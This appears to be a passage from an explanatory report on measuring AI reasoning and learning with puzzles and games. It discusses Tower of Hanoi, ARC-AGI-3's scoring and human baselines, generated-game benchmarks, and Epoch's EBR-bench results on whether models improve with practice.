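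The harness kept track of the discs and supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could plan the solution or remember the position by itself. But as the puzzle grew, the error rate per move stayed about the same, so the difficulty of a long Hanoi puzzle doesn't lie in the individual moves.

### A test of newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different puzzle, in which the model must discover a hidden formula one term at a time. Given the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output, it must identify which three of 12 variables make up the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

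The model has to cancel the effects of all the earlier terms in each example before it can isolate the effect of the new one. This takes 480 small checks with 15 earlier terms and 8,160 with 255. Without tools, Sol solved all ten puzzles with 15 earlier terms and Opus solved six. With 127 earlier terms, each model solved 3 out of 100. With 255, Sol solved one and Opus none.

Small errors accumulating over many terms could produce a fall this steep. If Opus gets through 15 terms 60% of the time, a constant error rate per term would give it a success rate of about 1% on 127 terms, not far from the 3% it achieved. But ten puzzles are too few to estimate the 60% precisely. The researchers also tested nothing between 15 and 127 terms, so they can't say where the fall begins.

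When the models could write and run code, the collapse disappeared. With 255 earlier terms, Opus solved 49 out of 50 and Sol solved 44 of the 46 that it completed. An experiment with two small Qwen models suggests that this improvement depends on running the code. After a model had solved one step with a program, the researchers left the program in view but no longer let the model run it. On the next step, both models did no better than chance.

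The failure shows a limit on how much exact calculation these models can do without running code. Most agents can run code, so it is hard to call this a limit on what the models can do in practice. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later and may be able to do more calculation without code.

### Choosing what to increase

Adding discs to Tower of Hanoi tests how long a model can keep following a procedure. To test planning, a puzzle has to make the model look further ahead. *Think Fast* (2026) does this with the Tower of London, a puzzle from neuropsychology with three coloured balls on pegs that hold three, two and one. The number of balls and pegs stays the same, but the shortest solution ranges from one move to seven. Only a shortest solution counts as correct, so a model can't succeed by moving balls aimlessly. Even the hardest puzzles need only seven moves, so a fall in accuracy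 can't be due to slips accumulating over hundreds of moves.

Other puzzles get harder as the number of possibilities to rule out grows. In ZebraLogic, a 2025 benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, a model must work out who lives in which house from clues such as "the person with the cat lives next to the doctor". With *n* houses and *m* kinds of attribute there are (*n*!)^*m* possible arrangements, or 216 for three houses and three attributes and about 10^17 for six of each. The benchmark also counts how often an automatic solver runs into a contradiction and has to back up, since two grids of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty depending on the clues. Models' accuracy fell steeply as either measure rose.

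A designer can also limit how much information the model can collect. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction*, created 96 hidden rules, such as a code that turns letters into numbers. A model can try inputs for 10 or 20 turns before it has to predict the outputs for new ones. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored above 70% on most of the easy rules and around 40% on most of the hard ones. Varying the number of turns, unlike varying the complexity of the rule, shows how efficiently a model experiments.

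Memory load is harder to isolate, because longer puzzles usually require a model to remember more. One approach is to run the same puzzle in several ways. *LEAD* (2026) compares models that keep the full history of their moves with models that see only the current position and make one move at a time. If a model fails with the full history but succeeds with only the current position, the individual moves aren't too hard for it. It probably fails because it loses track of the position or struggles with the growing history.

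Testers can use existing collections of puzzle generators instead of writing their own. Reasoning Gym, released in 2025, has more than 100 generators, covering subjects such as algebra, logic and graph problems. Each has adjustable difficulty and a program that checks answers. The collection is meant for training models as well as testing them, so a high score may partly reflect practice on the same generators.

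*PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 15 less familiar puzzles, some from a magazine column for computer scientists and some written for the benchmark. It has an easy and a normal level, which differ in puzzle size. In single-player puzzles, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 0.64 at the easy level to 0.48 at the normal level, but o4-mini scored 0.44 at both and Grok 3 mini rose from 0.17 to 0.22. Two levels are too few to plot a curve, and the margins of error are far larger than these differences.

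The scoring may also hide the effect of puzzle size. Many single-player puzzles score a model relative to the best result, so the scores don't change if a larger puzzle makes every model's result worse by the same proportion. The two-player games have the same problem, because both players face the larger board. A difficulty curve needs an absolute measure, such as the share of puzzles solved.

PuzzlePlex also complicates the argument that models should be allowed to write a program. On the easy single-player puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.64 when it played directly but 0.33 when it wrote programs to play, and even its best programs scored 0.53. Unlike Tower of Hanoi, these puzzles have no published solutions. Writing a program helps when the model knows or can work out a method, but otherwise it may work less well than playing move by move.

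### When a larger puzzle isn't harder

The number of moves is a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but typically went wrong by the fourth move in River Crossing. Lawsen points out that a Hanoi player who knows the method never has to choose between moves, whereas Blocks World offers many options at each turn. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer large river-crossing puzzles in training. Either explanation could be true, so sizes are compared only within a puzzle.

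A larger version of the same puzzle can have a shorter solution. In Apple's River Crossing, the boat holds two people when there are up to three pairs, and three people when there are more. Three pairs need 11 crossings, but four pairs can get across in nine. It wouldn't be strange for a model to do better with four pairs than with three, since the boat grows along with the group.

The wording of the task matters too. Apple's prompt for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, but the program that checked the answers accepted any solution that worked. The shortest solution to a large puzzle can be extremely hard to find, even though finding some solution is fairly easy. A model that followed the instructions would therefore have attempted a much harder problem than the one the researchers scored.

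Adding constraints can also make a puzzle easier. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hardest random problems for standard solvers have about 4.3 conditions per variable. With far fewer, almost any guess can be adjusted to work, and with far more, contradictions appear quickly. As a designer added conditions, accuracy would fall and then perhaps rise again. A designer who stopped at the lowest point might wrongly conclude that accuracy had collapsed for good.

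## Building games that no model has seen

Adding discs to Tower of Hanoi doesn't change the method, which a model can learn from its training data, so some researchers invent new games instead of enlarging known puzzles. Because nobody has played these games before, there are no expert ratings to compare a model with, and the designers have to show that people can win and that the rules work.

Researchers also have to decide how much to tell the player. If they explain the rules, a model that loses has probably planned badly. If they hide the rules, the player has to discover them by experimenting, as people do with an unfamiliar app, and a loss is harder to interpret because the model may have failed either to work out the rules or to use them. Prior knowledge causes a similar problem, since a picture of a key beside a door makes a game easier for anyone who knows what keys are for.

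The simplest score is whether the player finishes. But a program that presses buttons at random will eventually finish an easy level, so a designer who wants to measure learning may also count the player's moves.

ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules of its games, allows very little prior knowledge and counts the player's moves. Frontier models' scores on it rose from below 1% to almost 100% in less than six months.

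### Games without instructions

Designers at the ARC Prize Foundation made ARC-AGI-3's 135 games by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so slow thinking carries no penalty. The prompt states only that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy tutorial.

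*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, lists the knowledge that players may need for the games, which psychologists call core knowledge. Players should understand that objects persist and collide, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures and don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". Their public names are codes such as "ls20", because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

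The designers also had to make sure the games differed from one another. They checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

Automated players then searched for levels that someone could beat by luck. The designers wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient with tutorial levels, such as the first level of ls20, which random play beats once in 355 tries.

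The foundation published only 25 of the games. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test models over the internet, with a small risk that they leak to the companies running the models. The last 55 are fully private and are used for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

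The foundation was cautious because of its experience with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It suspects that developers, perhaps unintentionally, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own number-to-colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code.

### What "100% solvable" means

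The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that each game was solved by at least two people, not that everyone solved all of them.

The foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and nobody could play the same game twice. The designers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people finished. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

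This filter can let through games that most people can't solve. If each person has a 10% chance of solving a game, the chance that at least two of ten succeed is 1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 26%. Some of the accepted games seem to be that hard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten players solved r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35 and 2 of 12 solved sp80. Across all 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%.

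This figure may understate what people can do, because many gave up quickly. The typical failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20. Players had about nine games in a session and earned a bonus for each one they solved, so it made sense to move on from a difficult game.

*momom2's shortform*, on LessWrong, objects to comparing "100% human-solvable" with an AI score below 1%, because the AI score also depends on efficiency and no comparable score exists for an average person. The objection is fair. Ten people played the public game ft09, which has six levels. Four finished it, and the other six completed three, two, two, one, zero and zero levels. Under the AI scoring rules, the ten would average at most 46%, even if they wasted no moves. But the best models scored around half a percent at the time, so the gap between people and AI was still large.

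### Counting moves

If a model completes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h* actions, its score for the level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

A model that takes as many actions as the baseline scores 100%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning between them doesn't lower the score. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. Levels that the model doesn't complete score zero.

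The score therefore combines how far a model gets with how efficiently it plays, so an efficient model that gets stuck halfway can outscore an inefficient one that finishes. In a six-level game, a model that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as the baseline, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. A model that completes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%.

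Squaring the ratio penalises blind search. The program that won the foundation's 2025 preview competition was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and then tried as many as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, and the foundation wanted a benchmark where such methods would not do well.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player, and early commentary describes it that way. In April 2026, the foundation changed it to the median player. The foundation had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the best players, so the old baseline partly measured luck.

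The new baseline is the median among people who completed that level, so it doesn't represent the typical tester. When four or five people finish, the baseline is the third-best result. If four of ten testers finish, the baseline player did better than seven of the ten.

The foundation also let models score slightly more than 100% on a level, so that excellent play on other levels could make up for one poor one. A game's total still can't exceed 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the maximum for a level as 115%, although the formula in the paper would allow 132%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

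To save money, the foundation stops a model on a level once it has taken five times as many actions as the median human. Any level a model completes therefore scores at least (1/5)², or 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in March, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily. Its low score came mainly from failing to finish levels, not from using too many actions on the levels it finished.

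### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's other publications give these scores on the semi-private games:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
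| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of the jump in September came from a new harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Astra scored lower in the standard harness, at 62.7%, but this was still more than twice the July record.

The benchmark no longer separates the best models, but it still separates smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% in September, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October.

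In May, when every model was still failing, ARC Prize tried to find out why. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of public games. Staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, coding agents compared it with the models' reasoning, and a person then checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model worked out what a control did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to copy a picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 discovered both actions within six moves but never combined them into a plan.

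Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout, and wasted moves testing that theory. Knowledge of old games can inflate a model's score on those games, but here it hindered the model's play.

Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 played on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, and Opus won it in 37 moves. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

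Opus tended to settle on a mistaken theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others. The description of GPT-5.5 is less certain because the model didn't reveal its reasoning in the standard test. The foundation retested it in a mode that asked for explanations, which may have changed how it played. The analysis also doesn't count how often each problem occurred, so it can't show how much fixing any one would have raised the score.

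By July, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was playing differently by translating games into algebra, including equations for reflections, and it had solved five public games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra went further and invented a shorthand for each game, which it used to record object positions, the rules it had found and its next moves. One note listed, in order, three changes to make to the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

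The foundation found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people, even after they learned to win.

Measuring efficiency in money gives a different result. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses.

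The foundation considers Astra's result a major advance in learning unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It points out that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

The private games were new to Astra, but their style was not, because the foundation had released the first previews in July 2025. A developer could have built thousands of similar games for training, and outsiders can't tell how much such practice, if any, contributed to the score. Still, the private games use different mechanics from the public ones, so a model would need to have learned something fairly general to solve almost all of them.

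### Letting programs write the games

Replacing a used-up set of games by hand takes months. A language model can write hundreds in a day, but many of them won't work.

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 two-player games, with rulebooks and code, for $1,162. They removed games that crashed or never ended, then trained programs to play the rest by having them play against themselves. They kept a game only if one version of its program beat another more than 80% of the time, and the losing version became the language models' opponent. This showed that each opponent was beatable, but not that a newcomer could learn to beat it from the rulebook.

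After filtering, gg-bench had only 126 games. Models received the rules and a list of legal moves. Ordinary models such as GPT-4o won 7–9% of their games, and models that reasoned at length won 31–36%. All of these models are now old. No people played, so the benchmark doesn't show how hard the games are for humans.

Filtering also changed the mix of games. Number games rose from 20% to 37% of the set, probably because they are easy to program, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%. The quality of the games depends on the model that writes them. When the researchers used GPT-4o instead of o1, only ten games passed the filters, and eight were nearly identical versions of tic-tac-toe.

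*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an ordinary program to assemble betting games from parts. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at an opponent's card at the risk of losing a chip. Kings lower a hand's value, and a pair of jacks raises it. The program produced 12,351 games and rejected most of them, for example because one seat had too great an advantage or some rules almost never applied. The researchers then chose 50 of the remaining 2,000 that differed from one another as much as possible.

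Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. They played each deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither player benefited from better cards. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its lead over GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models was too small to be certain.

The researchers also compared the models with perfect play. For 27 of the games, they calculated an equilibrium strategy, against which an opponent can at best break even on average when the players swap seats. The five frontier models in this test came within a quarter of a chip per deal of breaking even, while the three weakest models lost almost a chip per deal. Researchers can use exact solutions instead of a human baseline to measure how much better a player could do.

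These results help explain the scores on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% in March and Astra scored 99.9% in September. The two models perform almost equally in GENSTRAT, where players receive a rulebook. This suggests that GPT-5.4 could already plan well once it knew the rules, and that ARC-AGI-3 was hard mainly because the model had to discover them. But ARC-AGI-3 also differs from GENSTRAT in using pictures and taking many more moves.

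Frontier models break even against perfect play in the easier games, so those games can't show the models' limits. The larger games might, but they are too big to solve exactly on one machine, so the researchers can only compare models with one another on them. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide as on the whole set, but the top six were still too close to rank.

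Results on the original 50 games also predicted the order of the models on ten new betting games almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. They predicted the order nearly as well on six other games, which included a board game, a market and a negotiation.

The automatic checks missed some mistakes. After the tournament, the researchers found a serious bug in the game program and 12 rulebooks that gave the wrong timing for a hidden cost. When they reran the affected matches, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking. Because both players in a match had faced the same mistakes, the ranking was less vulnerable to them than an absolute score would be.

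### Hiding only the cards

Public benchmarks can end up in training data, but keeping a benchmark fully private makes it hard for outsiders to check. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) introduces TCG-Bench, a trading card game similar to Magic: The Gathering. The game's rules and software are public, but the 30 cards used for official scores are secret. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them without rebuilding the game.

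To test whether practice matters, researchers trained a small model on 2,000 examples of play, and its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. This is good evidence that experience with a game can raise scores even when the exact positions are new, and it supports the ARC Prize Foundation's worry about similar puzzles.

Researchers can adjust the opponent's strength. Before each move, the opponent plays out every option *k* times at random and chooses the one that wins most often. The models' average win rate fell from 35.8% when *k* was 1 to 2.5% when it was 1,000, so raising *k* can keep the test difficult as models improve.

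The low scores are less informative about the models. Reading the models' replies more leniently raised one model's win rate from about 20% to 33%, so some of the losses came from formatting. The paper also reports that the models did worse than a player making random moves, which is a reason to suspect the set-up as well as the models. The paper has no human baseline, and the models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind today's frontier.

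### Adapting games that people enjoy

Games written by a program may have little to do with skills that people use. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) started instead with popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC game shop Steam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game, then a person played it and asked for changes until it was playable and fun, which took an average of 4.7 rounds. The researchers made 100 games this way, published ten and kept the other 90 private.

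The researchers recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes apiece. The models played for the same amount of game time, but the harness paused the game every second so they could choose their next actions. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 8.5 on a scale where the median person scores 100 on every game.

That figure is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when a model scores very low on some games. A model that scored 20 on two-thirds of the games and 1 on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 7 but an ordinary average of almost 14. The actual results were similar, with models typically reaching 10–30% of the human score on games where they made progress and scoring below 1% on another 30–40% of the games.

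The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. They did about as well on games that need quick timing as on those that don't, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap. But the models all date from early 2026 or before, when every model was also failing ARC-AGI-3.

As with Slay the Spire 2, a model may benefit from having read about the original game. The researchers can reduce this advantage by having players invent new rules, which is quicker than designing a game from scratch.

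### Knowing when to guess

Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s, also makes players discover a hidden rule. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, turned it into a single-player benchmark. The model plays a card and learns whether the secret rule allows it. The rule might be "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even". After each card, the model may guess the rule. It earns more points for guessing correctly sooner and loses two points for each wrong guess.

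There are 26 rules, and each model plays each of them three times with different cards. The same rule can be worded in many ways, so a language model turns each guess into code, and a program compares it with the true rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. This also accepts guesses that the player could never tell apart from the true rule. If the rule is "same colour as the last card" and the first card is red, then "only red cards" is correct for the rest of the game.

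The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 17.3 points out of 30. No player could reach 30, because finding the rule takes at least a few turns. The benchmark has no human baseline, and the models tested are from 2025.

Eleusis also shows that a model can know the answer and still score badly. Compared with waiting a turn, guessing now gains one point if the model's rule is right and loses two if it is wrong, so the model should guess when it is more than two-thirds sure. When models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was too cautious. It rarely guessed wrong, but it waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule. Without penalties for wrong or late guesses, it would have scored over six points more.

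### A ten-room dungeon

One person can also build a useful test. In April 2026, a blogger named James wrote a text adventure with ten rooms and three keys, and kept it private. In *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, James explains that the hardest puzzle was a crank that turned a distant room. A diagram beside the crank showed the room's position, but earlier models interpreted the crank as changing only the diagram.

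James's harness gave the models a map and made them write down and revise their theories. Claude Fable 5 worked out the rotating room in two trials out of three but never escaped. In the summer, Claude Opus 5 finished the dungeon in 76 turns, when the minimum was 48. It solved the crank puzzle partly by luck. While checking a wrong theory, it walked back through another room and noticed that a passage had opened. It also made three wrong guesses about how to use a magnifying glass.

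James then checked whether any hints had leaked between parts of the harness and found none. Opus's mistakes along the way are further evidence that it hadn't memorised a solution.

It is less clear how much of the success was due to the new model. James had spent four months improving the harness on this one dungeon, and had changed it again the night before Opus won. James could separate the effects of the model and the harness by running Fable 5 again in the final harness and sending both models through a second dungeon.

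## Testing whether a model improves with practice

Solving an unfamiliar game on the first attempt takes quick reasoning, but skilled work often depends on improving over many attempts. A new employee who struggles in the first week may be excellent by the third month. A win rate such as SpireClimb's can't show whether a model learns from its losses, and ARC-AGI-3 measures learning only within a single game. Researchers test whether practice helps by having a model play the same game repeatedly, starting from the beginning each time.

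Playing a game doesn't change a language model the way practice changes a person's brain, because the model's training ended before release. The model can carry over what it learns only as text, in the record of the session and in any notes it saves to files. When the record grows too long, the harness compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. If neither the summary nor the notes includes the reason the model lost its third game, it may lose the fourth in the same way.

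A learning score measures how much practice helps:

*L* = *S*_many − *S*_few

Here *S*_many is the score after many practice games and *S*_few is the score with almost none. Suppose one model scores 12 with or without practice, while another goes from 5 to 12. Both finish at 12, but their learning scores are 0 and 7. A high starting score limits the learning score, since a model that starts at 18 out of 21 can't gain more than 3.

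### An obscure board game

Epoch AI built EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and completes missions. Epoch's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains the choice. Few people know the game, so models probably haven't memorised it. It consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision is unlikely to be the main cause of a low score. It requires long-term strategy and careful play on each turn. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch uses once, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

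Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current rules of the test. Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which offer 21 objectives, such as completing a mission or unlocking a reward. The model gets the rulebook, a card-lookup tool and a map, but it has to discover which achievements count as objectives. It plays ten times, and its score is the better of the last two playthroughs. It knows that only those two count, so it can use the first eight to experiment. Epoch repeats the procedure five times for each model.

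Taking the better of two games raises the score a little. If a model's scores follow a bell curve, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so a model with more variable scores gains more. This increase mostly cancels out in the learning score, because both terms use the better of two games.

### No improvement over 30 games

In the first results, from 1 July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played up to 30 times. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Epoch had one to three runs per model, so it could have missed a small improvement, but it is unlikely to have missed one that brought a model close to the human player's score.

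The models' main tactical weakness was handling fatigue. Fatigue works like damage in other games, but the player loses cards from their deck instead of health points. An in-game day ends when the deck runs out, so the same cards serve as health, time and resources. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, and their day lasts about 15 rounds. With random play, the player loses 3.5 cards per round and the day lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round, and their days lasted 7.7 rounds.

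These figures fit a formula. A deck has 24 cards, so if ordinary play also uses one card per round, a day with *f* fatigue per round lasts 24 / (1 + *f*) rounds. Over five days, the expert gets 75 rounds and the models get about 39, so the models have about half as many rounds to complete objectives, however well they choose them.

Practice didn't make the models better at avoiding fatigue either. This is stronger evidence that they weren't improving than the flat scores are, because a player who was slowly improving might go several games without completing an extra objective.

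The models also explored very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. They choose among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 broad types of deck. Every model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and at least one model never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice playthroughs, 21 to 24, as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones.

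A model might fail to improve because it writes poor notes or because it can't use good ones. Epoch tested this by giving the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, depending on the model, but were still far below the expert. Poor notes therefore explained part of the gap, but the models also had trouble using good advice.

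Epoch later wrote a more specific guide, which recommends a deck and lists the steps to take. Models gained more from it than from the first guide, which may have been too general for them to apply. But doing well with the more specific guide mostly shows that a model can follow instructions.

### Compaction and the human baseline

Epoch warned in July that a better setup might raise the scores. It had tried letting the models run code, and had tried the coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex, without much effect. The point at which the harness compacts the session turned out to matter more. The first results used a threshold of 250,000 tokens. On 27 July, Epoch raised this to about 90% of each model's context window, or roughly 900,000 tokens for most of the models. In August it compared the two settings. One objective is worth about 4.8 percentage points:

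| Model | Change in score from compacting at 250,000 tokens instead | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

GPT-5.5 did much worse when it kept more of the session. Details of old games may have distracted it, or the more frequent summaries when it kept less may have made it draw more lessons from those games. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

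For a while, Epoch reported each model's better result, which slightly favours models with noisy scores. Since September it has compacted the context at 250,000 tokens for every model except the Claude Fable series, the only models that clearly benefit from a higher threshold. Different settings are fair when the aim is to find each model's best performance, but someone who runs GPT-5.5 with a different threshold can't expect the same score.

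Epoch also recruited 15 people to provide a better human baseline, because the July comparison relied on one player's recollections. It found them through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. The players, whose experience of the game varied, used a text version built on the same engine as the models' version, with the same information where possible. Like the models, they had ten playthroughs, two of which counted. They earned a 25% bonus for completing 10 objectives and another 25% for completing 15. The best human score so far is a perfect 21.

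The conditions didn't match exactly. People could stop early if they named their two scored playthroughs in advance, so they couldn't pick their best games afterwards, but they could wait until they felt ready. Epoch also excluded two people who dropped out, which may have raised the human average if they quit because they were doing badly.

Epoch also calculates learning scores differently for people. It can start a model afresh, so it compares the ten-game run with a separate run in which the model plays only twice and knows that both games count. People can't forget what they've learned, so Epoch compares their scored games with their own first two. That could exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the early games didn't count and may not have tried for a high score. But when Epoch read the records, it found that participants had tried earnestly from the start.

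### One powerful card

In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a profile of a researcher who works on the benchmark. Using the card avoids much of the fatigue management and travel planning that Epoch wants to measure. Earlier models had used it too, but none had discovered how powerful it was.

On 22 September, Epoch banned the card and deleted it from all the reference materials. Epoch wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game, not whether they can find "one weird trick".

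There is a good case against the ban. Epoch AI had criticised models for trying too few strategies, and Astra then found a better strategy than any earlier model had. The strategy was within the rules, the best human participant had used it, and Epoch's newsletter called it creative. Researchers who change a game whenever a model beats it can keep a benchmark unsolved indefinitely.

But leaving the card in would have made the benchmark much less useful. Every model that found the card would score close to 21, so the test couldn't distinguish between them or show whether they had learned to manage fatigue. Banning it was reasonable for future comparisons, as long as Astra's earlier result still counts as evidence that it can find a winning strategy in an unfamiliar game.

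That result may not be evidence of learning from practice, because Astra might have seen the card's potential while reading the card list before its first game. Running Astra with the card and only two playthroughs would help to settle this. If it scored almost as well, practice contributed little to its success.

The ban also complicates the comparison with people, who played with the card available. A model without it faces a harder game than the best human did. Comparisons with older models are probably more reliable. Epoch tested several other models with and without the card and found no significant difference, so it kept the older scores. It plans to keep testing new models with the card too, but will use only games without it for the leaderboard.

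### The audit and the October scores

Generality Labs, which later found a problem with Epoch's chess puzzles, audited EBR-bench in July under a contract with Epoch. Apart from a bug in the game software, which Epoch fixed, the auditors thought highly of the game as a test. They were less satisfied with it as a test of learning, and said the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that it doesn't draw out the models' full abilities.

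The auditors pointed out that models can learn in EBR-bench only through their notes and compaction summaries, and suggested turning these off in some runs to see how much they help. Epoch AI considered this impractical because models compact several times in a single playthrough, but said its two-game runs serve a similar purpose because they leave much less room for notes and summaries. Those runs can show whether practice helps, but not whether the notes or the summaries are responsible.

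They also found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and compacting between games rather than during them. Epoch declined because it considers organising notes and coping with compaction part of the skill it is testing.

The auditors also suggested using the same compaction method for every model. Epoch found this compelling but kept each developer's own method, since that is what people would normally use. The auditors wanted many more playthroughs too. Epoch had been doing runs of 18 playthroughs alongside the usual runs of ten, but dropped the longer runs in September because the extra games cost a lot and made little difference.

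Epoch accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn. Its approach is useful for predicting how a model will perform out of the box. The auditors' approach is better for finding out whether a model can learn at all, because in Epoch's setup a model that can learn might still score zero if the harness compacts its session at a bad moment.

At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. A score can be negative by chance, or because a model writes down a bad strategy and sticks to it. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained between two and three. Epoch says more capable models also write better notes.

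Five objectives is a large gain, but smaller gains are hard to tell from luck. If a model's score typically varies by two objectives from one run to the next, then with five long runs and five short ones, the margin of error on the learning score is about 2.9 objectives either way, so a gain of two could easily be chance. Opus 5.5's gain comes from one experimental setting, and it would be exaggerated if that setting were picked as the best of several. Still, several models improved, which would be unlikely if none of them were learning.

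### Twelve hours of feedback

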